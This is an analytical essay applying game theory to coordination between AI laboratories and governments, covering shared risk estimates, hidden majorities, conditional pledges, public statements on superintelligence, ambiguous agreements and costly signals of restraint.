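Suppose two laboratories both start from a 20% chance of disaster, and each runs its own safety test. The test has a 60% chance of raising an alarm if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Laboratory A gets no alarm and lowers its estimate to 11%. Laboratory B gets an alarm and raises its estimate to 43%. When they announce these figures, each can work out the other's test result, and both revise their estimates to 27%. If sole leadership is worth 7 and a disaster is worth −20, as before, A's payoff from racing alone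 falls from 4.8 to 1.5, which changes A from a lead-seeking type to an assurance type.

Exchanging estimates can also weaken restraint. If neither laboratory got an alarm, both would announce 11%. Each would learn from the other's matching estimate that the other's test had also been clean, and both would lower their estimates to 6%. The payoff from racing alone would then rise to 5.8.

Aumann's theorem has no counterpart for values. If A values sole leadership at 12 instead of 7, its payoff from racing alone is still about 6.5 after it accepts the 27% estimate. Learning that B cares less about the lead gives A no evidence about how much A should care. Two laboratories could share all their test results, agree completely about the danger, and still be different types.

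Even for beliefs, Aumann's agreement theorem makes strong assumptions. A commenter on *Contra Common Knowledge* is suspicious of the theorem's counterintuitive conclusion and notes that it relies on Aumann's own formal definition of common knowledge. The theorem also assumes a shared prior, which is probably the bigger problem for AI, because people start with very different views about how machines might get out of control, and no laboratory's test results explain those differences. The announced estimates must also be sincere, and a laboratory that wanted its rival to slow down would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. So when experts keep disagreeing in public about AI risk, they may have different priors, or they may doubt each other's honesty or judgement.

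### Hidden majorities

Most members of a group may be willing to hold back without any of them knowing that most are. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of a regime that nobody supports but that everyone assumes the others support.

People often maintain this ignorance by hiding what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which *Steven Pinker the problem with common knowledge* describes as pretending to believe something because of peer pressure. In Kuran's models of revolution, each person has a threshold, which is how much open dissent they need to see before they join in. For example, ten senior researchers at a laboratory might all privately favour slowing down. One will say so alone, two will speak once two others have, and the other seven have thresholds of three, four, and so on up to nine. The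 first researcher speaks and nobody follows. If one of the two who needed two others had needed only one, all ten would have spoken. An outsider would see near-unanimous confidence in the first case and a revolt in the second, although all ten researchers privately favoured slowing down in both.

A laboratory's public enthusiasm for speed is therefore weak evidence that its staff are enthusiastic. But silence doesn't prove that a hidden majority favors restraint. The researchers may be quiet because they disagree with the one who spoke, and an attempt to reveal a majority may show that there isn't one.

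### Public statements on AI

People worried about AI have tried to make their concern common knowledge through several public statements. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. After that, none of the three could easily deny knowing that the others acknowledged the danger. But the statement didn't mention slowing down, let alone commit anyone to it.

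The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. According to its introduction, it aims to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and prominent people oppose rushing to build superintelligence. The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 32,000 people soon signed. The institute also reported a poll in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo.

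A list of signatories this varied is hard to dismiss as the view of one political camp, although it also causes difficulties when signatories want different things. It shows wide support that many people may not have known existed. But few of the signatories run a frontier laboratory, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether laboratories would hold back.

The statement also leaves open who would enforce a prohibition and how. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any concrete version would be much less pleasant to sign. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement can first establish that people care, and that they can then work out specific plans. Alexander is describing common knowledge of motives, while Ball is asking what action everyone is supposed to expect. Both matter, and a statement that makes the motives common knowledge may make the action easier to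 negotiate.

Hassabis and Amodei came closer to describing an action at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. If they were sincere, they publicly identified themselves as assurance types. But Amodei also expressed doubt about enforcement, in a remark Fudenberg and Koh also quote, and so revealed that he did not expect joint restraint. Neither man specified how long a pause would last, what it would cover, or who counted as a competitor.

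The requirement that every competitor pause is also hard to meet. If a laboratory thinks each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59%. That is below the 2/3 the laboratory needs if a single racing rival would spoil the pause for everyone.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a post that appeared after such remarks, urges Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk to sign. It argues that their public comments are already close to the statement's position, and that common knowledge of this would make it harder for them to dismiss coordination as impossible. The post's author also suspects that they find it convenient to believe coordination is impossible. That may be unfair, but the belief can be self-fulfilling whatever its origin, because a developer that hears its rivals call coordination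 hopeless has less reason to expect restraint from them.

A reply to the post suggests that a willing leader might not sign because a company looks hypocritical if it calls for a prohibition while continuing to build the technology. To address this, the reply proposes stating explicitly that any commitment applies only if the world coordinates. Others may agree with a statement but dislike an ambiguous term, or not want to be exposed by signing alone. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that someone is seeking a lead.

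### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge has such a clause built in, because it takes effect only when enough others have joined. American states have made one in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Member states will award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined.

In the running example, each developer could pledge to hold back if the other makes the same pledge. If only one pledges, the pledge lapses, both race, and each gets 2, the same as without a pledge. If both pledge and an outside enforcer holds them to it, each gets 4. Pledging therefore cannot leave a developer worse off and may gain it 2. This also holds for lead-seeking types, because an enforced pledge removes the option of racing alone.

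Without an enforcer, a lead-seeking type could sign, wait for the pledge to take effect, and then race. The pledge removes an assurance type's fear of being the first to commit, and because it takes effect publicly, it leads both developers to expect the same action. But an assurance type still needs to be 2/3 confident that the other signatory isn't a lead-seeker, unless later rounds give a lead-seeker enough reason to keep the pledge.

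Conditional pledges can also reveal a hidden majority. In the open version, ten researchers stayed silent, nine of them waiting for somebody else to speak. Suppose an organiser instead collects their signatures privately and promises to publish them only if everyone's condition is met. The most cautious researcher needs only nine others, so all ten can sign and have their names published together.

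It is difficult to choose how many laboratories must sign a pledge before it takes effect. If each of six laboratories has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others, a pledge that needs all six has a 53% chance of taking effect, and one that needs at least five has an 89% chance. But under the five-laboratory rule, one competitor may still be racing when the pledge takes effect, so laboratories that would pause only if every competitor did would have no reason to sign.

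## When revealing motives weakens an agreement

Openness about motives can also end cooperation that was working. A developer may hold back only because it doesn't know that its rival wants the lead. Allies may back the same rule for reasons that would divide them if revealed.

### Hidden and revealed types

Suppose that developers meet in random pairs and play the running example once, and that a pair with two equilibria reaches the better one.

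Suppose 70% of developers are assurance types and nobody can tell the types apart. An assurance type is then 70% confident that its rival will restrain, just above the 2/3 it needs, so it restrains. It gets 4 if its rival also restrains and 0 if its rival races, for an average of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A lead-seeker races, and gets 5 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival also races, for an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. The average over all developers is 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 4.1 = 3.19.

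Now suppose both types in each pair become common knowledge before anyone chooses. In the 49% of pairs with two assurance types, both parties restrain and get 4 each. Every other pair has at least one known lead-seeker, so both parties race and get 2 each. The average payoff falls to 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.98.

If only 60% of developers are assurance types, revealing motives increases restraint instead. Everyone races and gets a payoff of 2 when motives are hidden, but when motives are revealed, the 36% of pairs that contain two assurance types hold back.

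| Assurance types | Motives | Developers that restrain | Assurance type's payoff | Lead-seeker's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Hidden | 70% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.19 |
| 70% | Revealed | 49% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.98 |
| 60% | Hidden | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 60% | Revealed | 36% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.72 |

Assurance types gain from openness in both cases. At 70%, the lead-seekers lose more than the assurance types gain, because they can no longer race against rivals that trust them.

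At 70%, both developers restrain in the same number of pairs whether motives are hidden or revealed. All the harm comes from the 42% of pairs that contain one developer of each type. When motives are hidden, the lead-seeker gets 5 and its rival gets 0. When motives are revealed, each gets 2, so their total falls from 5 to 4. One could reasonably object that this is not harm, since openness has only stopped one developer from exploiting another. For people outside the two companies, the harm depends on whether two racing developers are much more dangerous than one. If a single racer creates nearly all the danger, revealing motives harms them little.

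The result also depends on the invented payoffs. If the payoff for restraining alone were −2 instead of 0, the combined payoff of the developers in a mixed pair would be 3 when motives were hidden and 4 when they were revealed. Revealing motives would then raise the average payoff whatever the share of assurance types.

Even with the original payoffs, openness is usually the better choice for someone who doesn't know the share of assurance types, p. Openness lowers the average payoff by p(1 − p) when p is above 2/3 and raises it by 2p² when p is below 2/3. Near the threshold, the loss is about 0.22 and the gain is about 0.89, so a mediator who knew only that p was close to 2/3 would need to be more than 80% sure that p was above 2/3 for secrecy to be the better choice. If p is 70% but developers with hidden motives race because they expect each other to, openness raises the average payoff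 from 2 to 2.98.

Repeated play can remove the harm from revealing motives. If every developer follows GRIM and has a discount factor above 1/3, each gets a payoff of 4 in every round whether or not its rival knows its type. In a long relationship, a lead-seeker has most reason to hide impatience, because a rival that knew the lead-seeker was too impatient to keep the agreement would never hold back in the first place.

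### A truce that depends on doubt

If two parties are both known to want the lead, repetition doesn't help them cooperate when they know which round will be the last. Each expects the other to race in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a slight doubt about one player's motives can prevent this.

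A game of three rounds shows how, if the doubt is large. Developers A and B are both lead-seekers and weigh all three rounds equally. B thinks there is a 60% chance that A follows tit-for-tat, which means restraining in the first round and then copying B's previous move. The following is an equilibrium:

| Round | A's action | B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 4 |
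| 2 | Races | Restrains | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

A gets 11, whereas racing in the first round would have revealed its motives and earned it 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. B restrains in the second round because a rival that followed tit-for-tat would do the same and would then restrain again in the third round, when B plans to race. Over the last two rounds, B expects 6.2 from this plan and 5.8 from racing in both. A was only pretending to follow tit-for-tat, so B ends with 6. If A's motives had been common knowledge from the start, both would have raced in every round and got 6 each, so B's doubt made A better off and left B no worse off.

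In a longer game, a much smaller doubt is enough. Kreps and colleagues set the payoff from mutual racing at 0 and from mutual restraint at 1. On that scale, a lead-seeker in the running example gets 1.5 from racing alone and −1 from restraining alone. Let q be the probability that B gives to A following tit-for-tat, and n the number of rounds left. With these payoffs, the proof runs as follows:

1. Once it is common knowledge that A is an ordinary lead-seeker, both race until the end and get 0 in every remaining round.
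2. If A races just after B has restrained, it gives itself away, because a follower of tit-for-tat would never do that. A gains at most 1.5 from this breach.
3. As long as both have been restraining, B can continue until A races, and then race until the end. This earns B at least qn − 1 on average, so B will not accept less.
4. If A imitates tit-for-tat, its total stays within 2.5 of B's. A's expected payoff from imitation therefore also grows with the number of rounds left.
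5. When more than 2 + 7/q rounds remain, imitation is worth more to A than a breach.

If B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is a tit-for-tat player, A keeps imitating one as long as more than 142 rounds remain, however long the game is. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both developers would show restraint for at least the first 857, in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for both. The true number of rounds of restraint is probably higher, since Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose.

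They also show that the truce survives if B finds out that A is an ordinary lead-seeker, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A goes on imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it profits from the truce too. The truce also survives if A knows that B knows, as long as B isn't sure of that, and so on through further levels. It ends only when A's motive becomes common knowledge. A public announcement could therefore start a race even if it told neither developer anything new about the other's motives.

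In another version of the model, each developer is a lead-seeker but thinks there is a small chance that the other is an assurance type. Both can then hold back until the last few rounds, because each would take a single breach as proof that the other is a lead-seeker. This truce is less dependable, since it holds only if each side expects it to. It also requires each side to be unsure about the other. If it is common knowledge that A is a lead-seeker, both race from the start, however little A knows about B. A developer that admitted it wanted the lead would therefore end the truce.

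The experimental evidence is mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well. But in a later experiment, cooperation rose when players saw how their opponents had behaved in an earlier game, even though this should have removed the doubt that the truce relies on. Players became more trusting when they saw a good record, while a bad record had little effect.

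Developers can also avoid the problem without hiding their motives. The abstract of *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reports that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. The danger is therefore greatest for an agreement with a published end date, such as the pause in Gan's scenario, which ends in 2040. Rivals that expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely risk less by revealing their motives.

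### Agreement on the action but not the reason

Many agreements never mention a shared reason because the parties don't have one. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls these incompletely theorized agreements and finds them throughout the law. People can support the same statute protecting endangered species because they believe they have a duty to nature, because those species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that a driver broke it, without sharing a theory of punishment.

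Sunstein recommends, for practical reasons, that judges go no further into theory than a case requires. Judges have many cases and little time, and they have to keep working together. If a court ruled on why a law was right when it only needed to decide who had won, it would also be telling some citizens that their deepest convictions were wrong.

Two governments might accept the same cap on the size of AI training runs, one because it fears losing control of AI and the other because it has fallen behind and wants the leader to slow down. The second government could lose support at home over a preamble about human extinction, while one about fair competition could make the first suspect that it was helping a rival catch up. The governments could avoid both problems by specifying only the cap in the text.

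This doesn't require either government to hide its reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain made the point in a 1947 speech to a conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He was convinced that only his own justification of human rights was sound, and he expected a rationalist to be equally convinced of an incompatible justification. They could argue about this in public and still agree on a charter of rights, because their different reasons led to the same practical conclusions.

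Maritain wrote the introduction to UNESCO's 1949 book on human rights, which published 30 responses to a survey of thinkers around the world. Some scholars later cited the survey as proof that the principles behind human rights are universal. Goodale considers that implausible in *Letters to the Contrary*. In the archives he found 22 more responses and reasoned refusals to take part, including one from a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. An organiser who publishes only participants' contributions can make an agreement look broader than it is.

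The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have applied Sunstein's idea to the disagreement in their field between experts who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worry about catastrophes from more advanced systems. The two groups could back the same rules on military AI, or on publishing research that others might misuse, without first settling which danger matters more. Stix and Maas recommend this where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and action is urgent.

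They also argue that public quarrels weaken a field's influence on governments. In 2003, a heated public debate among nanotechnology researchers left outsiders with a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences during the cold war kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Two selected cases can't show that unity made the difference, especially since the missile experts also had links to senior officials and Soviet scientists.

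Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Parties that have never discussed their reasons don't know what would make their partners leave. In the example of the training cap, the government that has fallen behind might lose interest as soon as it caught up, and the other would have had no warning. If both had stated their reasons at the start, they could have planned for this. Agreeing too early may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer a different policy.

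### Agreement on the words but not the action

Parties can agree on a text that each reads in its own way, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. The Shanghai Communiqué, issued by the United States and China during Richard Nixon's 1972 visit, openly set out their disagreements on several subjects. On Taiwan, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China, of which Taiwan was part, and said that it did not challenge this position. Beijing could present this as a concession, while Washington could say that it had only described what others believed.

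Neither government would have signed a clear statement of the other's position, and the ambiguity allowed them to cooperate against the Soviet Union. But the disagreement soon returned. When they established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text again said "acknowledges", while the Chinese text used a word closer to "recognises". That year, Congress also passed a law providing for continued arms sales to Taiwan, and the two governments have argued about those sales ever since.

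The ambiguity lasted because neither side had to settle Taiwan's status to cooperate on other things. A limit on AI development is different because laboratories have to apply it every time they plan a training run.

Suppose two assurance types sign a pledge to develop AI "responsibly". A takes this to mean a pause, and B takes it to mean careful testing while development continues. Both follow GRIM and have a discount factor of 1/2. In the first round A pauses and gets 0, while B continues and gets 3. A concludes that B has cheated, and they race from then on. A's discounted total is 2 and B's is 5, but each would have got 8 if they had understood the pledge in the same way. If they had discovered the difference before signing and failed to resolve it, they would have raced from the start and got 4 each, so the ambiguity helps B and hurts A. It also leads A to believe, wrongly, that B is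 a lead-seeker.

An alliance can also depend on a single word. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, calls this a conflationary alliance. In about thirty long conversations between 2008 and 2018, he asked people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He lists 17 different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose, being awake and knowing where one's body is. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. Almost all of them nevertheless valued what they called consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

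Such an alliance grows as its members confuse more meanings of the same word. A member who asks for a definition could split the alliance into smaller groups, so the alliances that last tend to be those that discourage members from asking, whether or not anybody intends this. Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may be words of this kind in debates about AI, though he doesn't argue the point.

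His interviews are weak evidence because he took few notes and reported the answers from memory. Commenters also objected that he had steered people away from "awareness" and "experience", the near-synonyms most people would use to describe what they have in common. He might have found much more agreement if he had accepted those words. The mechanism is still plausible. Two companies can sponsor the same "AI safety" conference even if one understands the term as preventing loss of control and the other as preventing offensive output.

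Unlike the two companies, the members of Sunstein's endangered-species coalition want the same law, and would learn that they have different philosophies if they explained their motives. The companies would learn that they want different rules, which somebody would have to find out anyway before writing one. Sunstein observes that when people agree only on an abstraction, they leave the hard decisions to whoever has to apply it. Legislators creating regulatory agencies have often told them to require whatever is "feasible" or provides "a margin of safety", leaving officials to decide what that means.

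Such disagreements can appear early, as they did in the dispute over an open letter in March 2023. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gave several reasons, including propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. Thousands of people signed it for different reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, signed although he was more worried about the misuse of unreliable systems than about superintelligence.

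Others refused to sign because of the reasons the letter gave. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the letter cited, objected that it focused on imaginary digital minds and neglected exploited workers, appropriated data and the concentration of power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, refused because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Leaving out the reasons might have won over some critics who disliked the letter's picture of the future, but not Yudkowsky, who would still have thought the request too weak.

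No major laboratory announced a pause, so the signatories never had to decide together how to use one. The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols. Someone worried about propaganda would have wanted very different protocols from someone worried about loss of control.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some alliances combine a moral motive with a commercial one. The economist Bruce Yandle named them in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a short 1983 article about American regulation. In his account, Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers support the same laws because they get the Sunday trade. Yandle came to this idea after working as a government economist, when he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in abolishing the costly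 rules that applied to them.

According to the Cato Institute, Yandle concluded that social regulation lasts when both Baptists and bootleggers demand it. The Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat, and the bootleggers supply resources. That reason can change. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later paper by another economist, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one American administration to the next.

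Yandle lists new information among the things that can upset such an arrangement, along with new technology, population shifts and changes in costs. Voters may stop supporting a rule if scholars or journalists show that its costs to them exceed its benefits. An AI safety agreement could lose support in the same way if the public learned that a leading company favoured it mainly because smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

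In the running example, exposure can also change the company's own conduct. A side benefit of 1.5 was enough to make a lead-seeker keep to the limit if its rival did. Suppose that benefit comes entirely from a reputation for conscience. If the public discovers the commercial motive and the benefit falls to 0.75, restraint is worth only 4.75, less than the 5 from racing, so the company races. A benefit that doesn't depend on appearances, such as protection from new competitors, would survive exposure unless the public demanded changes to the rule.

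Exposure can also show a party which terms its allies might undermine. If Sunday closing reduces drinking, the Baptists have no reason to care why the bootleggers support it. But the bootleggers gain only if legal bars close and illegal sales continue, so they would oppose strict enforcement against themselves. Baptists who understood this motive would know to watch how the law was enforced. A safety campaigner allied with a large AI company might likewise accept its support for expensive licences but look closely at any exemption it proposed for its own systems.

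### Who made the proposal

Terms can also lose support when people learn who proposed them. During the cold war, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for nuclear arms cuts. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation.

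Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Negotiators usually propose terms that suit their own side, and they may know of advantages that the other side has missed, so who proposed the terms is some evidence of whom they favour. But this evidence can mislead. In a 2002 study, Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real proposal by Israeli negotiators. Those who were told that it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who were told that it came from the Israelis.

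Rivals who want the same terms can therefore benefit from having a third party propose those terms. The mediator may need to hide only who first suggested a clause, and the parties can still discuss what they want from it.

People also misjudge the motives behind a rival's actions. Scott Plous surveyed American senators in the 1980s and found that they preferred mutual disarmament to an American advantage, but believed that Soviet leaders would most like to arm while the United States disarmed. In the running example's terms, they saw themselves as assurance types facing a lead-seeker. The survey didn't cover Soviet leaders, so some of the senators may have been right about them.

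Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges studied two conflicts in 2014, one between Israelis and Palestinians and the other between Democrats and Republicans. People on each side thought their own side was motivated more by love of their group than by hatred of the other, but that the other side was motivated more by hatred. At least one side had to be wrong, and the answers suggest that both usually were. The bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate judgements.

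Developers with such a bias might gain nothing by disclosing their motives honestly. If two assurance types each had a 40% chance of mistaking the other's sincere announcement for a lead-seeker's trick, neither could be confident enough in the other's restraint to hold back.

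## How a party can make its motives believable

A developer cannot make its motives common knowledge by announcing them if every type of developer would make the same announcement. In the running example, both types would claim to be the assurance type, because both gain when a rival shows restraint, and a rival is more likely to do so if it thinks it faces an assurance type. The claim therefore gives the rival no reason to change its estimate of the developer's type.

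### When talk is enough

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for non-binding messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. It is most useful when motives are no longer in doubt. Once two developers have common knowledge that both are assurance types, they need only agree on when to stop, and neither gains by breaking a promise that the other believes.

When a party's motives are in doubt, what it says about them is informative only if some types of party would rather not be taken for peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found that fairly tough governments, which call themselves hawks, are one such type, but the running example has none.

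Hostile statements are easier to believe than friendly ones. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even cheap talk between adversaries can change how they see each other's intentions. A state that seems hostile may drive others to arm, find new allies or strike first, so it has reason not to threaten lightly. Likewise, a laboratory that said it would race regardless of what its rivals did would probably be telling the truth, since the statement could only make those rivals go faster. A promise to hold back carries no such penalty, so rivals have less reason to believe it.

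### The cost that separates two types

A costly signal reveals a party's type if a party of another type would lose more than it gained by copying the signal. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able workers.

Suppose developer B is known to be an assurance type and will show restraint only if developer A convinces it that A is one too. An assurance-type A gets a payoff of 4 if it convinces B and 2 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 2 to send a convincing signal. A lead-seeking A gets 5 if it convinces B and 2 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 3. The signal therefore separates the types only if sending it reduces an assurance type's payoff by less than 2 and a lead-seeking type's by more than 3.

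Charging both kinds of party the same price cannot make a safety motive believable. Both would pay 1.5, and neither would pay 3.5. Only a lead-seeker could gain by paying 2.5, so paying it would suggest that the party was seeking a lead.

To make a party's motives believable, a signal has to lower a lead-seeker's payoff more than it would lower the payoff of a party that cares little about leading. Suppose A publishes research that would have helped it get ahead. Publishing might lower the payoff by 1 for a developer that cares little about leading and by 3.5 for one that prizes the lead, whatever either does next. Only the first would publish. But a developer can also have lead-seeking payoffs because it is optimistic about risk, and that developer might publish as readily as an assurance type and then race.

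An upfront payment that is the same for both types is more useful when the game is repeated. If both sides follow GRIM, a lead-seeker that plans to race at once still gains only 3 by convincing its rival, because both race from the second round onwards. An assurance type gains 2 in every round, which adds up to 4 at a discount factor of 1/2 and 20 at a factor of 0.9. An upfront payment of 3.5 would therefore deter a developer that planned an immediate breach, but not one that planned to keep the agreement. A patient lead-seeker would also pay, so a rival could infer a developer's plans from the payment but not its motives.

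### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal: sinking costs, which a state bears up front whatever it does later, and tying hands, which imposes a cost later if the state breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on later conduct, so two other combinations are possible.

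| | Same cost whatever the party does later | Cost depends on what the party does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost, such as money spent on a show of intent | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that the party recovers by keeping its word |
| Paid later | Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tied hands, such as a reputation that the party loses by breaking a public promise |

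Most real signals combine different kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Membership of an international institution can also work in more than one way. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) lists both commitment and costly signalling among the main ways such institutions might influence states.

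A party can make a promise believable without revealing its motive by accepting a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a developer deposits 1.5 with a third party and loses it if it races while its rival restrains. A lead-seeker's payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3.5, so the lead-seeker now prefers mutual restraint. The rival would no longer need to know which type it faced, and the deposit would not reveal this, because both types would make it.

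Quek tested how the four kinds of cost affect credibility with 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over territory, where the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
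| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that all four kinds of cost can improve credibility when the cost is high, but only reducible costs do so when it is low. The evidence for installment costs is weak, since the difference between no cost and high cost could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The advantage of reducible costs at low levels is also doubtful. When the cost was zero, all four descriptions meant the same thing, yet the ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have mattered. Reducible costs started from the lowest rating and ended almost level with tied hands. A safer conclusion is that small sacrifices persuade few people. The participants were judging threats, and they might judge reassurances differently.

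### Reassuring a rival that fears domination

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four kinds of cost to the harder problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Restraint here means not using AI in this way, rather than not developing it. An adversary that doubted the promise might attack first.

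Their appendix models this with two states. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal. State B then either attacks or waits. If B attacks, each side loses c. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive A would gain V_D by using it, and B would lose V_B, which is more than c.

Suppose c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100. A restrained A gains only by avoiding the attack, so it would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to be trusted. An aggressive A also gains by dominating B, so it would accept up to 60. No sunk cost can separate the two types, because an aggressive A would accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would, which is also why no equal price worked in the running example. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A penalty that applies only if A uses its advantage can work if it is at least 50, because both types would then accept the penalty and leave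 B alone.

Making the penalty large enough is hard because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care what other states thought of it, and its own voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. The deposit of 1.5 in the running example has the same weakness. If the value of sole leadership rose by 3, a lead-seeker would get 6.5 from racing alone even after losing its deposit, so it would race.

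Patell and Guest call the other obstacle the type shift problem. A government can lose an election, and people can change their minds once they have more power. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today, but thinks there is a probability p that A will be aggressive by the time it has its advantage. Waiting then costs B an expected p × V_B, and attacking costs c, so B waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

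With these numbers the limit is 10%. Even perfect proof of A's present motives would not stop B from attacking if B saw an 11% chance that those motives would change. In the running example the limit is 1/3, because an assurance type needs to be 2/3 confident in its rival.

Patell and Guest present this as a way a tied-hands commitment can fail. But a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter one that became aggressive later, so the formula applies only if the new government wants dominance more than it wants to avoid the penalty.

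The same formula shows why uncertainty can help. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that A would get it if so, and a 30% chance that A would then use it against B. The combined probability is 6%, so B waits. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be much more feasible when the adversary has such doubts than when it is sure it would be dominated.

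### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest discuss ten measures, the last three of which they consider speculative.

| Measure | How it would reassure | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular contact gives evidence of American aims | Noisy evidence, best used alongside costlier measures |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that define how AI systems should behave | AI systems would refuse to help threaten another state's survival | Useful as a signal, but developers cannot yet guarantee compliance |
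| Limits built into hardware | AI systems would lack the most threatening capabilities | Could take several years to develop, and general research might still produce weapons |
| Appointments | Leaders would have a record of using force sparingly | Probably weak alone |
| Rules for government use of AI | Audits and public procedures would make a change of course visible | Adds small costs to breaking the promise |
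| More oversight of secret weapons programs | Congress would see more of what the military builds with AI | Could also alert rivals to new weapons |
| More congressional control over first strikes and covert action | A president who acted alone would pay a higher political price | Strengthens tied hands, though ambitious reforms are less likely to pass |
| Escrow | A third party would hold American assets and keep them after a breach | Among the more promising costs, but unfamiliar |
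| Active shields | Weapons would fire only in response to an attack | Must be hard to deceive and make up enough of the arsenal |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike would disable important American assets | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Several of these measures could fail because of their details. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might use no soldiers and be over in a day. If the United States put assets in escrow, it could attack after getting them back. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely while American developers use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips after a breach, and they would remain valuable as AI advanced.

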